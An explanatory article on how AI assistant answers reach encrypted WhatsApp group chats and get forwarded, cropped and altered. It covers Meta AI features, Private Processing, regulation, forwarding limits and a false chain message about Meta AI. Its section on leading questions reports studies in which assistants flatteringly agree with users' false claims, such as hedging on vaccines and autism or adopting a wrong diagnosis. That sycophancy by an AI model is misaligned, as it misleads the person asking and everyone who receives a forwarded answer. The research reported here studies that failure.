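# AI assistants in encrypted group chats and the forwarding of their answers

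## How AI answers enter encrypted group chats

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as Meta AI and ChatGPT, that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them about symptoms, medicines and elections. Some then share the answer with relatives or neighbours in a group chat on WhatsApp or a similar app by forwarding it, pasting the text or sending a screenshot. Recipients cannot see the conversation it came from, and often cannot tell that an assistant wrote it.

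When a group chat is end-to-end encrypted, neither the company that runs the app nor the company that built the assistant can track an AI answer shared there. So nobody can count the AI answers in circulation, and most research on forwarding deals with forwarded messages in general. The ways an answer can enter a group are easier to document because the companies describe their own features. The route determines how much of the original exchange the group sees.

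### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the sender's and recipients' devices can make it readable again. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta and has about three billion users, uses the Signal protocol to encrypt personal messages this way in both one-to-one and group chats. WhatsApp says no one outside a chat, not even WhatsApp or Meta, can read the messages.

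WhatsApp can still see a good deal about a group. It knows the members' phone numbers, which it needs to deliver messages, and any group name, description and picture. It uses these details to ban groups that it suspects of abuse. It also estimates a user's country or city from their phone number and internet address. WhatsApp says it keeps no general log of who writes to whom, but can look this up once it has identified a problem and sometimes receives legal orders for such information. The company could therefore know that a group with "diabetes" in its name exists and who its members are, without knowing that one of them posted advice on insulin doses there.

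Encryption also does nothing about the members themselves. Each of them holds a readable copy of everything, and can send it elsewhere.

### Asking in front of the group

In the most public route, a member tags the assistant by typing "@Meta AI" and a question into the group, and the answer appears in the same chat. WhatsApp's product page illustrates this with a group named "Travel club" that gets tips for a trip to Europe. Everyone in the group sees the question and the answer, and can tell that the answer came from an assistant.

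Meta also sees the questions that people tag Meta AI to answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, explains that a tagged question is not end-to-end encrypted even though the chat around it is, and that Meta may use it to train its AI or for other purposes in its privacy policy. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients read a message, and when someone writes to Meta AI, Meta is a recipient. Its model runs on Meta's own servers and must process the readable text of the question to answer it.

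A member of a group chat can share other members' messages with Meta AI, even if those members never use it themselves. Meta promises in *Privacy Matters* (2023) not to train its AI on private messages "unless you or someone in the chat chooses to share those messages". It added a clarification on this point in November 2025.

### Carrying an answer over from somewhere else

A member can also ask an assistant privately and post the answer in the group. The assistant's developer receives that whole exchange but nothing from the group chat. The group sees only what the member chooses to post, which may be the full answer with the question above it or two sentences with no sign of their source. A screenshot can lose context just as pasted text can.

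WhatsApp has been making Meta AI easier to use alongside ordinary chats. Mallick (2026), in *Whatsapp Introduces New Side Chat with Meta AI*, reported a feature that lets people consult Meta AI during a conversation with friends or family. In November, WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026) described another change, which lets some testers of the Android app open several separate chats with Meta AI, each with its own name and picture. These appear in the chat list alongside chats with people. A logo over the picture marks them as AI for the person asking, but a group that receives the answer as pasted text doesn't see the logo.

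Other companies' assistants can also appear in the chat list, but they connect through WhatsApp's business interface, and messages to businesses have weaker protection than messages between friends. WhatsApp does not count business chats as end-to-end encrypted because many firms store their messages with Meta. Meta's *Data Privacy & Security* says that its Cloud API, a hosted version of the business interface, keeps messages for at most 30 days. Someone who consults another company's assistant through the Cloud API is therefore trusting both that company and Meta with the question.

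### Summaries and Private Processing

An AI feature can also summarize the group's own messages. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) introduced an optional tool that does this for unread messages. It is off by default, and the company at first offered it only in selected markets. A member requests a summary without typing a question, only that member sees it, and the others are not notified. If the unread messages include a long forward about a vaccine, a busy member may read only the summary, and nobody else in the group can check how closely it matches the original.

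To produce a summary, a model needs readable messages, which encryption is supposed to keep from Meta. The company's solution is a system it calls Private Processing. The engineers at Meta who announced it in April 2025 set out the sequence:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential. This proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose copy it is.
2. The phone fetches public encryption keys from an outside delivery network.
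3. It connects to Meta's gateway through a relay that a third party runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Meta and WhatsApp.
4. Before it sends any messages, the phone checks the machine at the far end. That machine is a "trusted execution environment", hardware that seals a running program off from the rest of the computer and from the people who operate it. It supplies a fingerprint of its software, and the phone compares this with a ledger in outside hands. If the two do not match, the phone does not connect.
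5. The phone encrypts the request with a short-lived key that Meta and WhatsApp do not have, and sends it. For a summary, the request contains only the messages that the user asked to have summarised.
6. The model writes its response inside the sealed machine, which stores no messages.
7. The response returns to the phone in encrypted form, and the machine keeps no access to the messages once the session ends.

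The relay and the anonymous credential also make it harder for an attacker inside Meta to send a chosen person's messages to a machine the attacker has tampered with, because Meta does not know whose request is arriving. Meta promised an in-app log of the requests each user's phone has made, and said it would publish the software images so that outside researchers could inspect them.

With end-to-end encryption between members, Meta never holds the key, but Private Processing makes messages readable on a computer in Meta's data centre, where the hardware and outside checks on its software protect them. Meta's engineers acknowledge that researchers "have repeatedly demonstrated the ability to bypass TEE guarantees" (a TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the sealed environment that processes the messages) and that physical attacks can defeat it too. They respond with further layers of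 protection, such as encrypted memory and a ban on remote access. EFF treats Meta's inability to view the messages as the company's claim, and notes that Meta has released two audits listing the problems found and what it did about them. On this evidence, a summary exposes much less to Meta than a tagged question does, and somewhat more than not using AI.

### Advanced Chat Privacy and a rumour about it

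In April 2025, WhatsApp launched Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting for members who want to keep Meta AI out of a chat. According to EFF's guide, it stops members from exporting the chat, stops photos and videos from downloading automatically to their phones, and disables some Meta AI features, including tagging. The setting is off by default and applies to one chat at a time. Any member can switch it on or off, and a notice in the chat records the change. In a group, an administrator can limit this control to administrators by turning off members' permission to edit group settings. In a one-to-one chat, neither person can stop the other from changing the setting.

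The setting does not prevent members from taking screenshots, or from asking ChatGPT in another app and pasting the reply into the group.

Many people know of WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting only through a false chain message. *Es falso que la IA de Meta pueda acceder a "todos" tus* (2026), from the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, reproduces a version from July 2025. The message urges every group administrator to turn on the setting at once, claiming that AI will otherwise "legally" gain access to all the group's messages, the members' phone numbers and personal data stored on their phones. It ends by asking readers to share it with other administrators. Maldita.es lists 1,617 reports of the message and last updated its verdict in October 2026. In Germany, ntv's *Nein, Meta-KI kann nicht auf Whatsapp-Gruppenchats zugreifen* (2026) covered a variant that gave administrators until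 Saturday. Factly in India and Namibia Fact Check have also dealt with the message. It is ordinary forwarded misinformation about an AI assistant, and there is no evidence that an assistant wrote it.

The message's central claim is wrong. Meta AI receives the messages that tag it and those that someone deliberately shares with it. Factly, citing WhatsApp's help pages, adds that it cannot access the rest of the group chat or members' contact details. There was therefore no back door for the setting to close. But the setting is real and does restrict Meta AI, and without it any member may pass other people's words to Meta. A warning limited to these facts would have been accurate but would probably have spread less widely.

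### What is available in late 2026

It is uncertain whether the tag still works everywhere. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit and Facebook users in mid-September that "@Meta AI" had stopped responding in their groups, in some cases after working weeks earlier. Neither WhatsApp nor Meta had commented, and WhatsApp's help pages still described tagging as a supported feature. The article lists several possible explanations, including an outdated version of the app, a rollout that differs by region, and Advanced Chat Privacy, which blocks the tag by design. The chain message had been telling administrators to switch on Advanced Chat Privacy for over a year, so some groups may have lost Meta AI because a member believed the rumour. That is a guess, but it is a simpler explanation than a silent withdrawal by Meta,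 for which there is no evidence beyond the complaints.

The list of rival assistants on WhatsApp has changed several times in a year. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) recalled that until January users could choose from Meta AI, ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke. Meta had announced in October 2025 that it would ban its rivals. ChatGPT left on 15 January 2026, after more than 50 million people had used it on WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025). Microsoft's Copilot also left, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*. 9to5Mac reported at the time that Meta exempted people with Italian or Brazilian phone numbers from the ban.

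Regulators then forced a partial reversal. In March 2026 Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee in 30 mostly European countries, according to Çıtak's *Meta allows rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp in Europe for a fee*. The Commission judged that the fee amounted to a ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Ordered by EU to Halt WhatsApp Curbs on AI Rivals*, 2026). The order can last up to three years while the antitrust investigation continues (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

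ChatGPT has been available again on WhatsApp since 13 July, but only in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe after EU forces Meta to open* reports that it handles text, images and voice messages, and that users don't need an account. According to OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT* help page, access depends on the country code of the user's phone number, and there are usage limits. People message ChatGPT as a separate contact, so its answers reach a group when someone copies or forwards them there.

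Other messaging apps differ in what they encrypt, and those advertised as "encrypted" do not always encrypt groups end to end. Telegram hosts many chatbots, some of which members can add to groups, but only its one-to-one "secret chats" have end-to-end encryption. LINE, the main messenger in Japan, turns end-to-end encryption on by default under the name Letter Sealing. South Korea's KakaoTalk offers it only in an optional secret mode, and has had ChatGPT built into the app since October 2025. OpenAI opened its own group chats to users around the world in November 2025. Up to 20 people can share a conversation with ChatGPT, and all of them see the questions and answers. These chats are not end-to-end encrypted, because OpenAI's servers process everything in them.

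### What people ask an assistant on WhatsApp

Meta and OpenAI hold the logs of what people ask their AI assistants on WhatsApp, and outsiders cannot study them. The nearest substitute is *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2025), which analyses the first 11 months of a 15-month WhatsApp deployment of a general-purpose chatbot, also called WaLLM. The researchers recruited adults in Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States by asking participants to bring in others. The 96 users in the analysis produced 17,408 interactions, including taps on buttons and suggested questions as well as typed queries.

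The team drew a random tenth of the queries from the first three months, some 360 in all, and sorted them by subject. Health and well-being was the largest category at 28%, ahead of cultural and general knowledge at 17%. People asked why their gums ached and how soon they could travel after gallstone surgery. For comparison, the researchers cite a worldwide study of ChatGPT in which health accounted for 6.7%. The study had no separate category for politics, so it gives no share for political questions. About 12% of the sample were attempts to verify something. One user asked whether "they" could put mRNA vaccine in vegetables. This seems to be about a rumour the user had met elsewhere, possibly in a forwarded message, but the study did not trace where questions came from.

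Around 22% of typed queries made sense only with additional context, such as "what would be a good multivitamin in my case?" The reply may be sound for the person who asked but wrong for a relative who receives it as a forwarded message. The researchers also judged about 9% of the answers unacceptable because they were inaccurate or presented outdated information too vaguely for the user to notice. In nearly two-thirds of these cases, users did not correct the chatbot, rephrase or ask for another answer. Most of the unchallenged errors came well into a person's use of the service, so beginners' carelessness does not explain them. A group that receives only the answer has less information for spotting an error than the person who asked the question and saw the whole exchange.

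Nine per cent of 360 is only about 32 answers, and 6% of the users sent 80% of the queries, so the 28% for health may reflect the worries of a few people. WaLLM also ran on older models than people use now, so its error rate is a poor guide to current assistants. Everyone used WaLLM in a private chat, and Eltigani and colleagues recorded what people asked and how they reacted, but not which answers, if any, they shared with a group.

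## How answers are selected, cropped and copied

Members of a group chat choose which of an assistant's answers to forward, perhaps after rewording the question or arguing with the reply, and how much of each answer to send. These choices affect how likely a forwarded answer is to be right and how certain it sounds to a later reader, meaning someone who was not in the chat where the assistant gave it. An assistant's accuracy across all its answers is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the ones people forward.

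### Which answers people forward

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If users forward 2% of the right answers and 6% of the wrong ones, group chats receive 18 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The error rate is then 25% among forwarded answers, compared with 10% among all the assistant's answers, even though nobody has changed the text.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that people are three times as likely to forward a wrong answer as a right one. If the assistant improved until 98% of its answers were right and people's forwarding habits stayed the same, about 6% of the forwarded answers would be wrong. If people were instead three times as likely to forward a right answer as a wrong one, less than 4% of the original assistant's forwarded answers would be wrong.

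No study has measured this ratio for chatbot answers. Wrong answers may be forwarded more often, because an error is often more surprising than the truth, and few people forward advice to rest and drink water. But people also pass on advice because it worked for them, which favours right answers.

The closest evidence on what people choose to share comes from public Twitter. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) extracted 93,623 prompts from ChatGPT screenshots attached to English-language tweets up to March 2023. Software sorted the prompts into narrow topics, so even the largest held less than 1% of them. The largest was COVID-19 vaccination, with 650 prompts such as "Are the covid vaccines safe?", followed by rap lyrics with 637. Tweets with COVID-19 screenshots were more negative than those on the other leading topics. Some people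 may have posted these answers to complain about them, but a later reader who saw only the screenshot would not know that.

Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, extended the work to 14 languages and found that sharing habits differed. Chinese-language users mostly shared exchanges in which they used ChatGPT as a search engine, while Italian-language users tended to share problem-solving and entertainment. Both datasets end in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was a novelty that people liked to show off. Neither covers private messaging, and no study of chatbot screenshots appears to do so.

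### Leading questions and sycophancy

People can also influence an answer before they choose whether to forward it. Assistants tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is training on human ratings, since people often rate agreeable replies highly.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which a user writes, "I read that vaccines cause autism. Can you explain the mechanism?" A good answer rejects the premise and mentions that the original study was retracted for fraud. The sycophantic answer refers to "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated", without ever stating that vaccines cause autism. The person who asked might take this as a polite evasion. If they forward it to a parents' group without the question, it reads as an AI's neutral judgement that the matter is open.

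In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases, with another model playing the patient. The patient first described the symptoms, then insisted on a particular diagnosis for three more turns without adding any medical information. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right one.

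Seven of the nine models were open-weight models, which anyone can download but most people do not use for health advice. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were the free versions of widely used assistants at the time of the study. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the close but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted the claim and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it 2.8% of the time. These rates come from simulated patients who persisted through three rounds, so they do not measure how often real conversations go wrong.

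GPT-5.6 Luna also changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close but wrong diagnosis, usually to something the patient had not suggested. A person who keeps objecting may therefore get a different answer, even if it isn't the one they had in mind. If they then forward the last reply, the group sees the diagnosis but not the objections that led to it.

How often a model endorses a user's false claim also depends on when the user makes it. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested five open-weight models on 500 health questions. When the false claim was part of the opening question, the models endorsed it in 2.53% of trials. When the user raised the claim as an objection to a correct answer, the models endorsed it 6.99% of the time. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the second covers only conversations that began with a correct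 answer. An earlier test, SycEval, drew on the same collection of health questions and found the opposite, with a higher rate when the claim came at the start.

When answers are forwarded, objections seem more worrying than leading questions, whichever is more common. A reader who sees a leading question above an answer can discount the answer, but a screenshot of the end of a long argument doesn't show that the assistant was right at the start.

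Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,000 general-knowledge questions to 14 open-weight models. Accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points to 28%, when the wording presented a wrong answer as one that the user and the model shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Attributing the wrong answer to ChatGPT lowered accuracy less than attributing it to an expert. So a group member who pastes one assistant's mistake into another for a second opinion has a fair chance of getting a correction, provided they mention where the text came from.

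Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, compared wordings across 106 models, using personal choices such as a cat's name or a job offer. Ending a statement with "maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than ending it with "right?" Many newer models agree less when a statement ends with "right?" than when they are asked a neutral question. But when users said they had settled on an option, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. These choices have no correct answer, so the results measure agreement, not error. They suggest that newer models resist only one wording, and that a hesitant, worried user may get more agreement than a pushy one.

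### Asking until the wanted answer appears

An assistant may give different answers to the same question, because the underlying model chooses its words partly at random. Someone who dislikes one answer can start a new chat and try again. If each try has an independent 10% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, the chance of getting that answer at least once is 41% in five tries (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% in ten.

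A person can do this honestly, by doubting the first four answers, accepting the fifth and stopping there. The effect is the same when five members of a group each ask once and only the one with a striking answer posts it. Either way, the others see one answer and do not learn that four more contradicted it.

Repeated tries at a question are not fully independent, because an assistant may be reliable on one question and close to guessing on another. Asking again is most likely to produce a wrong answer where the assistant is already unreliable, so an average error rate overstates how often repeated tries produce one. Suppose that half of all questions have a 20% chance of a wrong answer and the other half have none. The average is still 10%, but five tries produce at least one wrong answer for only 34% of questions, compared with 41% if every question had a 10% chance.

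How often an assistant changes its answer when asked the same question again depends on the subject. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, along with how much each voter cared about those issues. They asked which party each voter should choose in the 2025 federal election. When they repeated the test, Gemini gave the same advice for 85% of the voters.

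The number of recommendations for each party hardly changed between the two runs, so the totals hid these individual reversals. A party supporter who wants a screenshot of Gemini recommending their party could exploit the reversals. However, the researchers submitted the voters' views in a table, and answers in an ordinary conversation may be more or less stable.

Practical advice seems more consistent. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran 270 questions about online security and privacy ten times each and judged the answers consistent for between 89.6% and 97.4% of the questions, depending on the model. Even so, two highly rated answers to one question contradicted each other about what a website's HTTPS (padlock) connection guarantees, and either would have looked authoritative as a screenshot.

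Moral judgements vary more. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models rated responsibility and similar matters in healthcare cases on five- or seven-point scales, ten times for each version of a case. Models gave their most common rating in a median of 63% to 84% of tries, depending on the question. Some of the differences were only one point on the scale, so they would not always amount to a different verdict.

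### What each way of copying keeps

The table below compares four ways to get a chosen answer into a WhatsApp group. A caveat is a condition, exception or statement of doubt attached to a claim. The forwarded tag is the "Forwarded" or "Forwarded many times" label that WhatsApp adds to messages sent with its forward button.

| Does it survive? | Forward button | Copy and paste | Screenshot | Share link |
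|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Only if the sender forwards it as well | Only if the sender copies it as well | If it is in the picture | Usually, on the linked page |
| The assistant's name | Only if the text mentions it | Only if the sender includes it | If it is in the picture | Yes, on the linked page |
| The date of the answer | No; the group sees when the forward arrived | No, unless the sender adds it | Sometimes | On some services |
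| Links to sources | Yes, if they are written out in the message | Often, but links behind words or buttons may vanish | At best as text that nobody can tap | On some services |
| Caveats | Yes, if they are in the same message | If the sender copies them | If they are in the picture | Yes, for readers who open the page |
| The forwarded tag | Yes | Not at first | Not at first | Not at first |

"Not at first" means that pasted text, a new picture or a link enters the group as an ordinary message and gains a tag only if someone later uses the forward button on it. A copy of a tagged message also loses the tag, which helps it escape WhatsApp's limits on forwarding. The entries describe what each method can carry, since nobody has measured what people usually keep.

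The forward button alters the text least, because it sends a message whole. It works only when the answer is already in the messaging app, as with Meta AI on WhatsApp. An answer from another app has to arrive by one of the other three routes.

A share link, which opens a web page with a copy of the conversation, preserves the most context. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from public links to five assistants. They could recover the text from all five, but the sources cited in answers only from Perplexity and Grok, and the time of each message only from ChatGPT and Grok. Like the Twitter screenshots, the collection is not a random sample of conversations, because it includes only those that people chose to share and whose links ended up in public web archives.

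The collection also gives an idea of how much a screenshot must leave out. Conversations averaged 4.6 turns, and the assistants' replies averaged about 1,100 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or several hundred English words. A few very long replies raise that average, and replies inside a messaging app may be shorter. But a reply of that length does not fit on one phone screen, so a person who wants a single screenshot has to choose a part, and is more likely to include the recommendation than the exceptions to it.

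There is good reason not to forward a whole conversation, because it can contain personal information. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, examined about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser extension. An automated detector flagged personal information in about 30,000 of them, and users had disclosed details about other people as well as themselves. A woman who has told an assistant about her father's illnesses may crop out the question to protect his privacy, but this also removes the facts that made the answer suitable for him.

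Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2026), in *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots*, identify six reasons for sharing a post as a picture:

- moving it to another platform
- keeping evidence in case the author deletes it
- combining several posts
- making a joke
- adding marks or comments
- discussing a post without giving its author attention

The first applies directly to assistants, since a screenshot is an easy way to move an answer from one app to another. Combining and marking matter too, because someone can place three agreeable answers side by side or circle one alarming word in a balanced paragraph.

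A screenshot captures only what was on the screen. Zaki and colleagues describe how taking a screenshot can separate a post from its original setting, hide its source and remove the parts a reader could have tapped or scrolled through. A screenshot can also contain another screenshot. In one of their examples, a Facebook account shared a picture of an Instagram post that was itself a picture of a tweet. People can also fabricate a screenshot entirely.

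Zaki and colleagues based their categories on observation and on examples from public social media posts, many of them about pizza and celebrities. They did not survey the people who shared the posts, and they mention messaging apps only in passing. Their list is therefore a sensible guide to why people might screenshot an assistant's answer, but it cannot show which reasons are common in private groups.

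### How a message changes from chat to chat

Each time someone forwards an answer to a new chat, they can shorten it. For example, a woman might ask an assistant whether her father can take ibuprofen for back pain. The assistant replies that a short course suits many adults, but that people with kidney disease should avoid it and those on blood thinners should ask a pharmacist first.

1. She pastes the reply into the family group without her question.
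2. A cousin forwards it to a neighbourhood group. The text stays whole and gains a forwarded tag.
3. A neighbour copies only the first half into a walking club's chat, to save people reading.
4. A walker sends a screenshot of that message to a colleague.
5. The colleague types it out for a group at work as "ibuprofen is fine for back pain".

A reader at work with kidney disease now has advice that the assistant told people with that condition not to follow. No one in the chain lied, but the neighbour removed the warning, and no one else saw it.

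Such losses can build up quickly. If each step kept a caveat with an assumed probability of 0.7, independently of the other steps, the caveat would survive one step 70% of the time, two steps 49% and five steps 17%. In practice, the forward button keeps nearly everything and retyping may keep very little, so the number of times people copy or rewrite an answer matters more than the number of chats it passes through. Early cuts also affect the most people, because everyone further along receives the shortened version.

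Nobody has tracked a chatbot answer through private chats like this, so the best comparison is with forwarded rumours. *The Evolution of Rumors on a Closed Platform during COVID-19* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) studied them on LINE in Taiwan. Users there can send suspicious messages to a fact-checking bot, which let the researchers examine texts that had circulated in private. They obtained 210,221 messages from January to July 2020 and analysed the 114,124 longer ones. They used software to group messages that shared much of their wording, so that each group held versions of one rumour, and then read the versions of several widely reported rumours in date order.

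According to one rumour, people should not go outside until the Lantern Festival on 8 February, and should then reassess the epidemic. As that date passed, new versions replaced it with March and then with a festival in late June. The supposed source also changed. Early versions quoted Zhong Nanshan, a Chinese doctor famous for his role in the SARS epidemic. Later ones added titles and his age, first as 78 and then as 84. From 1 April, every reported version quoted Chen Shih-chung, who led Taiwan's epidemic response. Reports peaked the next day, when the health ministry announced that the message was false. The publicity may have prompted some of those reports.

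A rumour about salt water combined two earlier messages. One credited China's falling case numbers to rinsing the mouth with salt water, and the other recommended drinking warm water with salt or vinegar. The combined version appeared on 27 March and spread widely within days. It quoted a hospital doctor who was in fact an orthopaedist. By April, people had reported translations into several languages, including English and Indonesian.

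A third message instead became milder. It began as a list of 18 precautions, the first of which strictly forbade going to public places. On 12 February a version appeared with 14 items that only advised people to go out less and ended with greetings from a medical association. This became the most widespread version, accounting for 333 of the 394 reports on 17 February. The milder wording evidently did not stop it from spreading, and the appeal to a medical association's authority may have helped.

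These cases support part of the ibuprofen story. People do edit messages as they pass them on, and the edits can change the date, the apparent source and the strength of the advice. But the cases do not show that messages always become more extreme, because edits can also add doubt. The researchers saw forwarders add disclaimers, such as a line saying that the text was for reference only and that they could not guarantee it was true.

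The LINE data contain only texts that someone found suspicious enough to report, and the researchers chose popular rumours for close reading. Their findings may not apply to messages that nobody altered or doubted. People might also rewrite an assistant's answer less than a rumour, because it is already in finished prose. A general disclaimer does not replace a lost caveat. A reader with kidney disease who sees that a message is "for reference only" still does not know that ibuprofen could harm them.

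## How far forwards travel and what forwarding limits do

The number of people who see a forwarded answer depends on how many chats each sender picks, how large those chats are and how many readers pass it on. WhatsApp's forwarding limit caps how many chats a sender can pick at once, and the company has tightened it several times since 2018 without reading anyone's messages. Research on these limits covers forwarded messages in general, often political images, and none of it examines answers from AI assistants separately.

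### WhatsApp's limits since 2018

Until July 2018, WhatsApp users could forward a message to up to 256 chats at once, and recipients saw no forwarded tag, according to MIT Technology Review. WhatsApp changed this after mobs in India killed people over rumours that had circulated in its groups. It began to tag forwards and tested a limit of 20 chats worldwide and five in India, Poynter (2018) reported. WhatsApp said in *More changes to forwarding* (2018) that the Indian limit was stricter because people there forward more than anywhere else. Six months later, WhatsApp applied the limit of five to everyone.

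In April 2020, WhatsApp announced that users could forward a message tagged "Forwarded many times" to only one chat at a time. Under another restriction, introduced in 2022, a message that is already a forward can go to up to five chats, but only one of them can be a group. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits* described this restriction in test versions of the app, and WhatsApp's help pages listed it as a general rule by the end of that year.

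| Date | Limit for one use of the forward button | Largest reach, with groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 chats | 65,536 |
| July 2018 | 20 chats (5 in India) | 5,120 (1,280 in India) |
| January 2019 | 5 chats | 1,280 |
| April 2020 | 1 chat, if the message has the "Forwarded many times" tag | 256 |
| 2022 | 5 chats including at most 1 group, if the message is already a forward | 260 |

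The last column uses 256 because that was the maximum group size when WhatsApp introduced most of these limits. PhoneArena's *WhatsApp expands message forwarding limit worldwide to contain spread of fake news* gives 5 × 256 = 1,280 for the limit of five. This counts the sender once in every group, so the message reaches at most 1,275 other people, and fewer if the groups share other members.

WhatsApp raised the maximum group size to 1,024 in November 2022. Someone who forwards a fresh message to five full groups can now reach 5,120 people, as many as 20 full groups held in 2018. Few groups are that large, but the example shows that a forwarding limit does little to restrict a message's reach without a limit on group size.

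The limits also apply to each forward separately, so a determined person can keep forwarding the same message to different chats. MacRumors noted in 2020 that the new rule only made this more laborious.

### How a phone counts forwards

Since WhatsApp cannot read messages to see whether one has gone viral, users' phones count the forwards. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that each message carries a hidden counter. When someone taps the forward button, their phone adds one to the counter and sends it along with the message. The recipient's phone uses the number to determine which tag to show and which limit to apply if the recipient forwards the message. The counter does not record who wrote the message or who sent it before.

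Researchers can read the counter if a member of the chat lets them. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) describes a tool that volunteers in India and Brazil used to donate their messages. In both countries, about 1% of the messages had the "Forwarded many times" tag.

That tag is easy to misread because the counter measures how many times a message has been forwarded in sequence, not how many people have received it. According to WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation*, the tag appears when a message has passed through a chain of five or more chats. If a campaigner forwards one picture directly to 300 groups, the counter is at one in every group. A joke that five friends pass along one by one gets the tag after reaching five people. A diagram in *Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Melo, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Brazil, follows a picture through 19 shares along several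 branches, and only one of the 19 copies gets the tag.

### A simulation of three limits

The best-known test of forwarding limits is a computer simulation, *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). Melo, Vieira and colleagues joined public WhatsApp groups about politics, 414 in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, and saved what people posted around national elections. Anyone can enter these groups through an invitation link. They used software to match copies of the same picture and found 784,000 distinct images.

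Most of these images appeared only once. Of those shared at least twice, 80% disappeared within two days, but some were still circulating two months later. The most popular appeared in more than 100 groups.

The researchers then used the membership lists to build a network in which two groups are linked if they have a member in common. They ran a model from the study of epidemics on this network, with misinformation in the place of a disease. Each person is in one of three states. A susceptible person has not received the message, an exposed person has received it but not shared it, and an infected person shares it. The model has three parameters:

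- Virality (α) is the probability that an infected person shares the message in a given round.
- Exposition (β) is the probability that an exposed person becomes infected.
- The forward limit (φ) is the largest number of groups to which an infected person can send the message.

A simulation starts with one randomly chosen infected person, who shares the message with at most φ of their groups. Everyone in those groups becomes exposed. Some of them become infected and share it with their own groups, and this repeats until everyone is infected.

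Melo and colleagues compared forward limits of 5, 20 and 256. With α and β both at 0.1, the message reached the whole network within about 60 rounds under every limit, and the lower limits slowed it only slightly. They also varied α from 0.001 to 1 and measured how long the message took to infect everyone. They write in their results that limits can slow the spread about tenfold at any level of virality, but in their conclusion they write that low limits delay it by up to about a hundredfold compared with 256. Both statements could be true if tenfold is typical and a hundredfold is the extreme, but they do not explain the difference.

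The effect also varied greatly by country. Melo, who reran the model for a thesis, points out that a limit of five affects only people who belong to more than five groups. The Indian data contained many such people, some in more than 300 groups, and the limits made a clear difference there. In Brazil and Indonesia, limits of 5, 20 and 256 gave similar results. A limit of one group slowed the spread substantially in all three countries, because many people belonged to at least two.

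The model could hardly have given any result other than the usual summary of this work, that forwarding limits slow messages but don't stop them. Nobody in the model ever loses interest, so an infected person keeps sharing the message for as long as the simulation runs. The simulation also includes only the largest connected part of each network. Under these assumptions, the message eventually reaches everybody with any limit of one or more, so the model can only be used to measure how much a limit delays a message, not to test whether it stops one.

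Two variations relax this assumption. In the 2019 paper, the researchers gave messages a limited lifetime. With a forwarding limit of five, a message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half the people, and one that lasted 150 rounds infected nearly all of them. In the thesis, Melo let people recover and become immune, as they might after reading a fact-check. Even a recovery probability of 0.001 per round kept the message from infecting everyone, and a probability equal to the virality soon halted it. How quickly people stop sharing therefore matters at least as much as how many groups they can send to.

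The delay itself could also help. If most images die out within two days, a message that spreads ten times more slowly may lose its audience before it gets far. But a message may still spread quickly. When the researchers tried to convert rounds into minutes using the timing of real posts in the Indian groups, a message reached 60% of people within 200 minutes under a limit of five. The team saw a good deal of automated, spam-like posting in those groups. With Indonesian timing, a message took more than two weeks to infect 80% of people.

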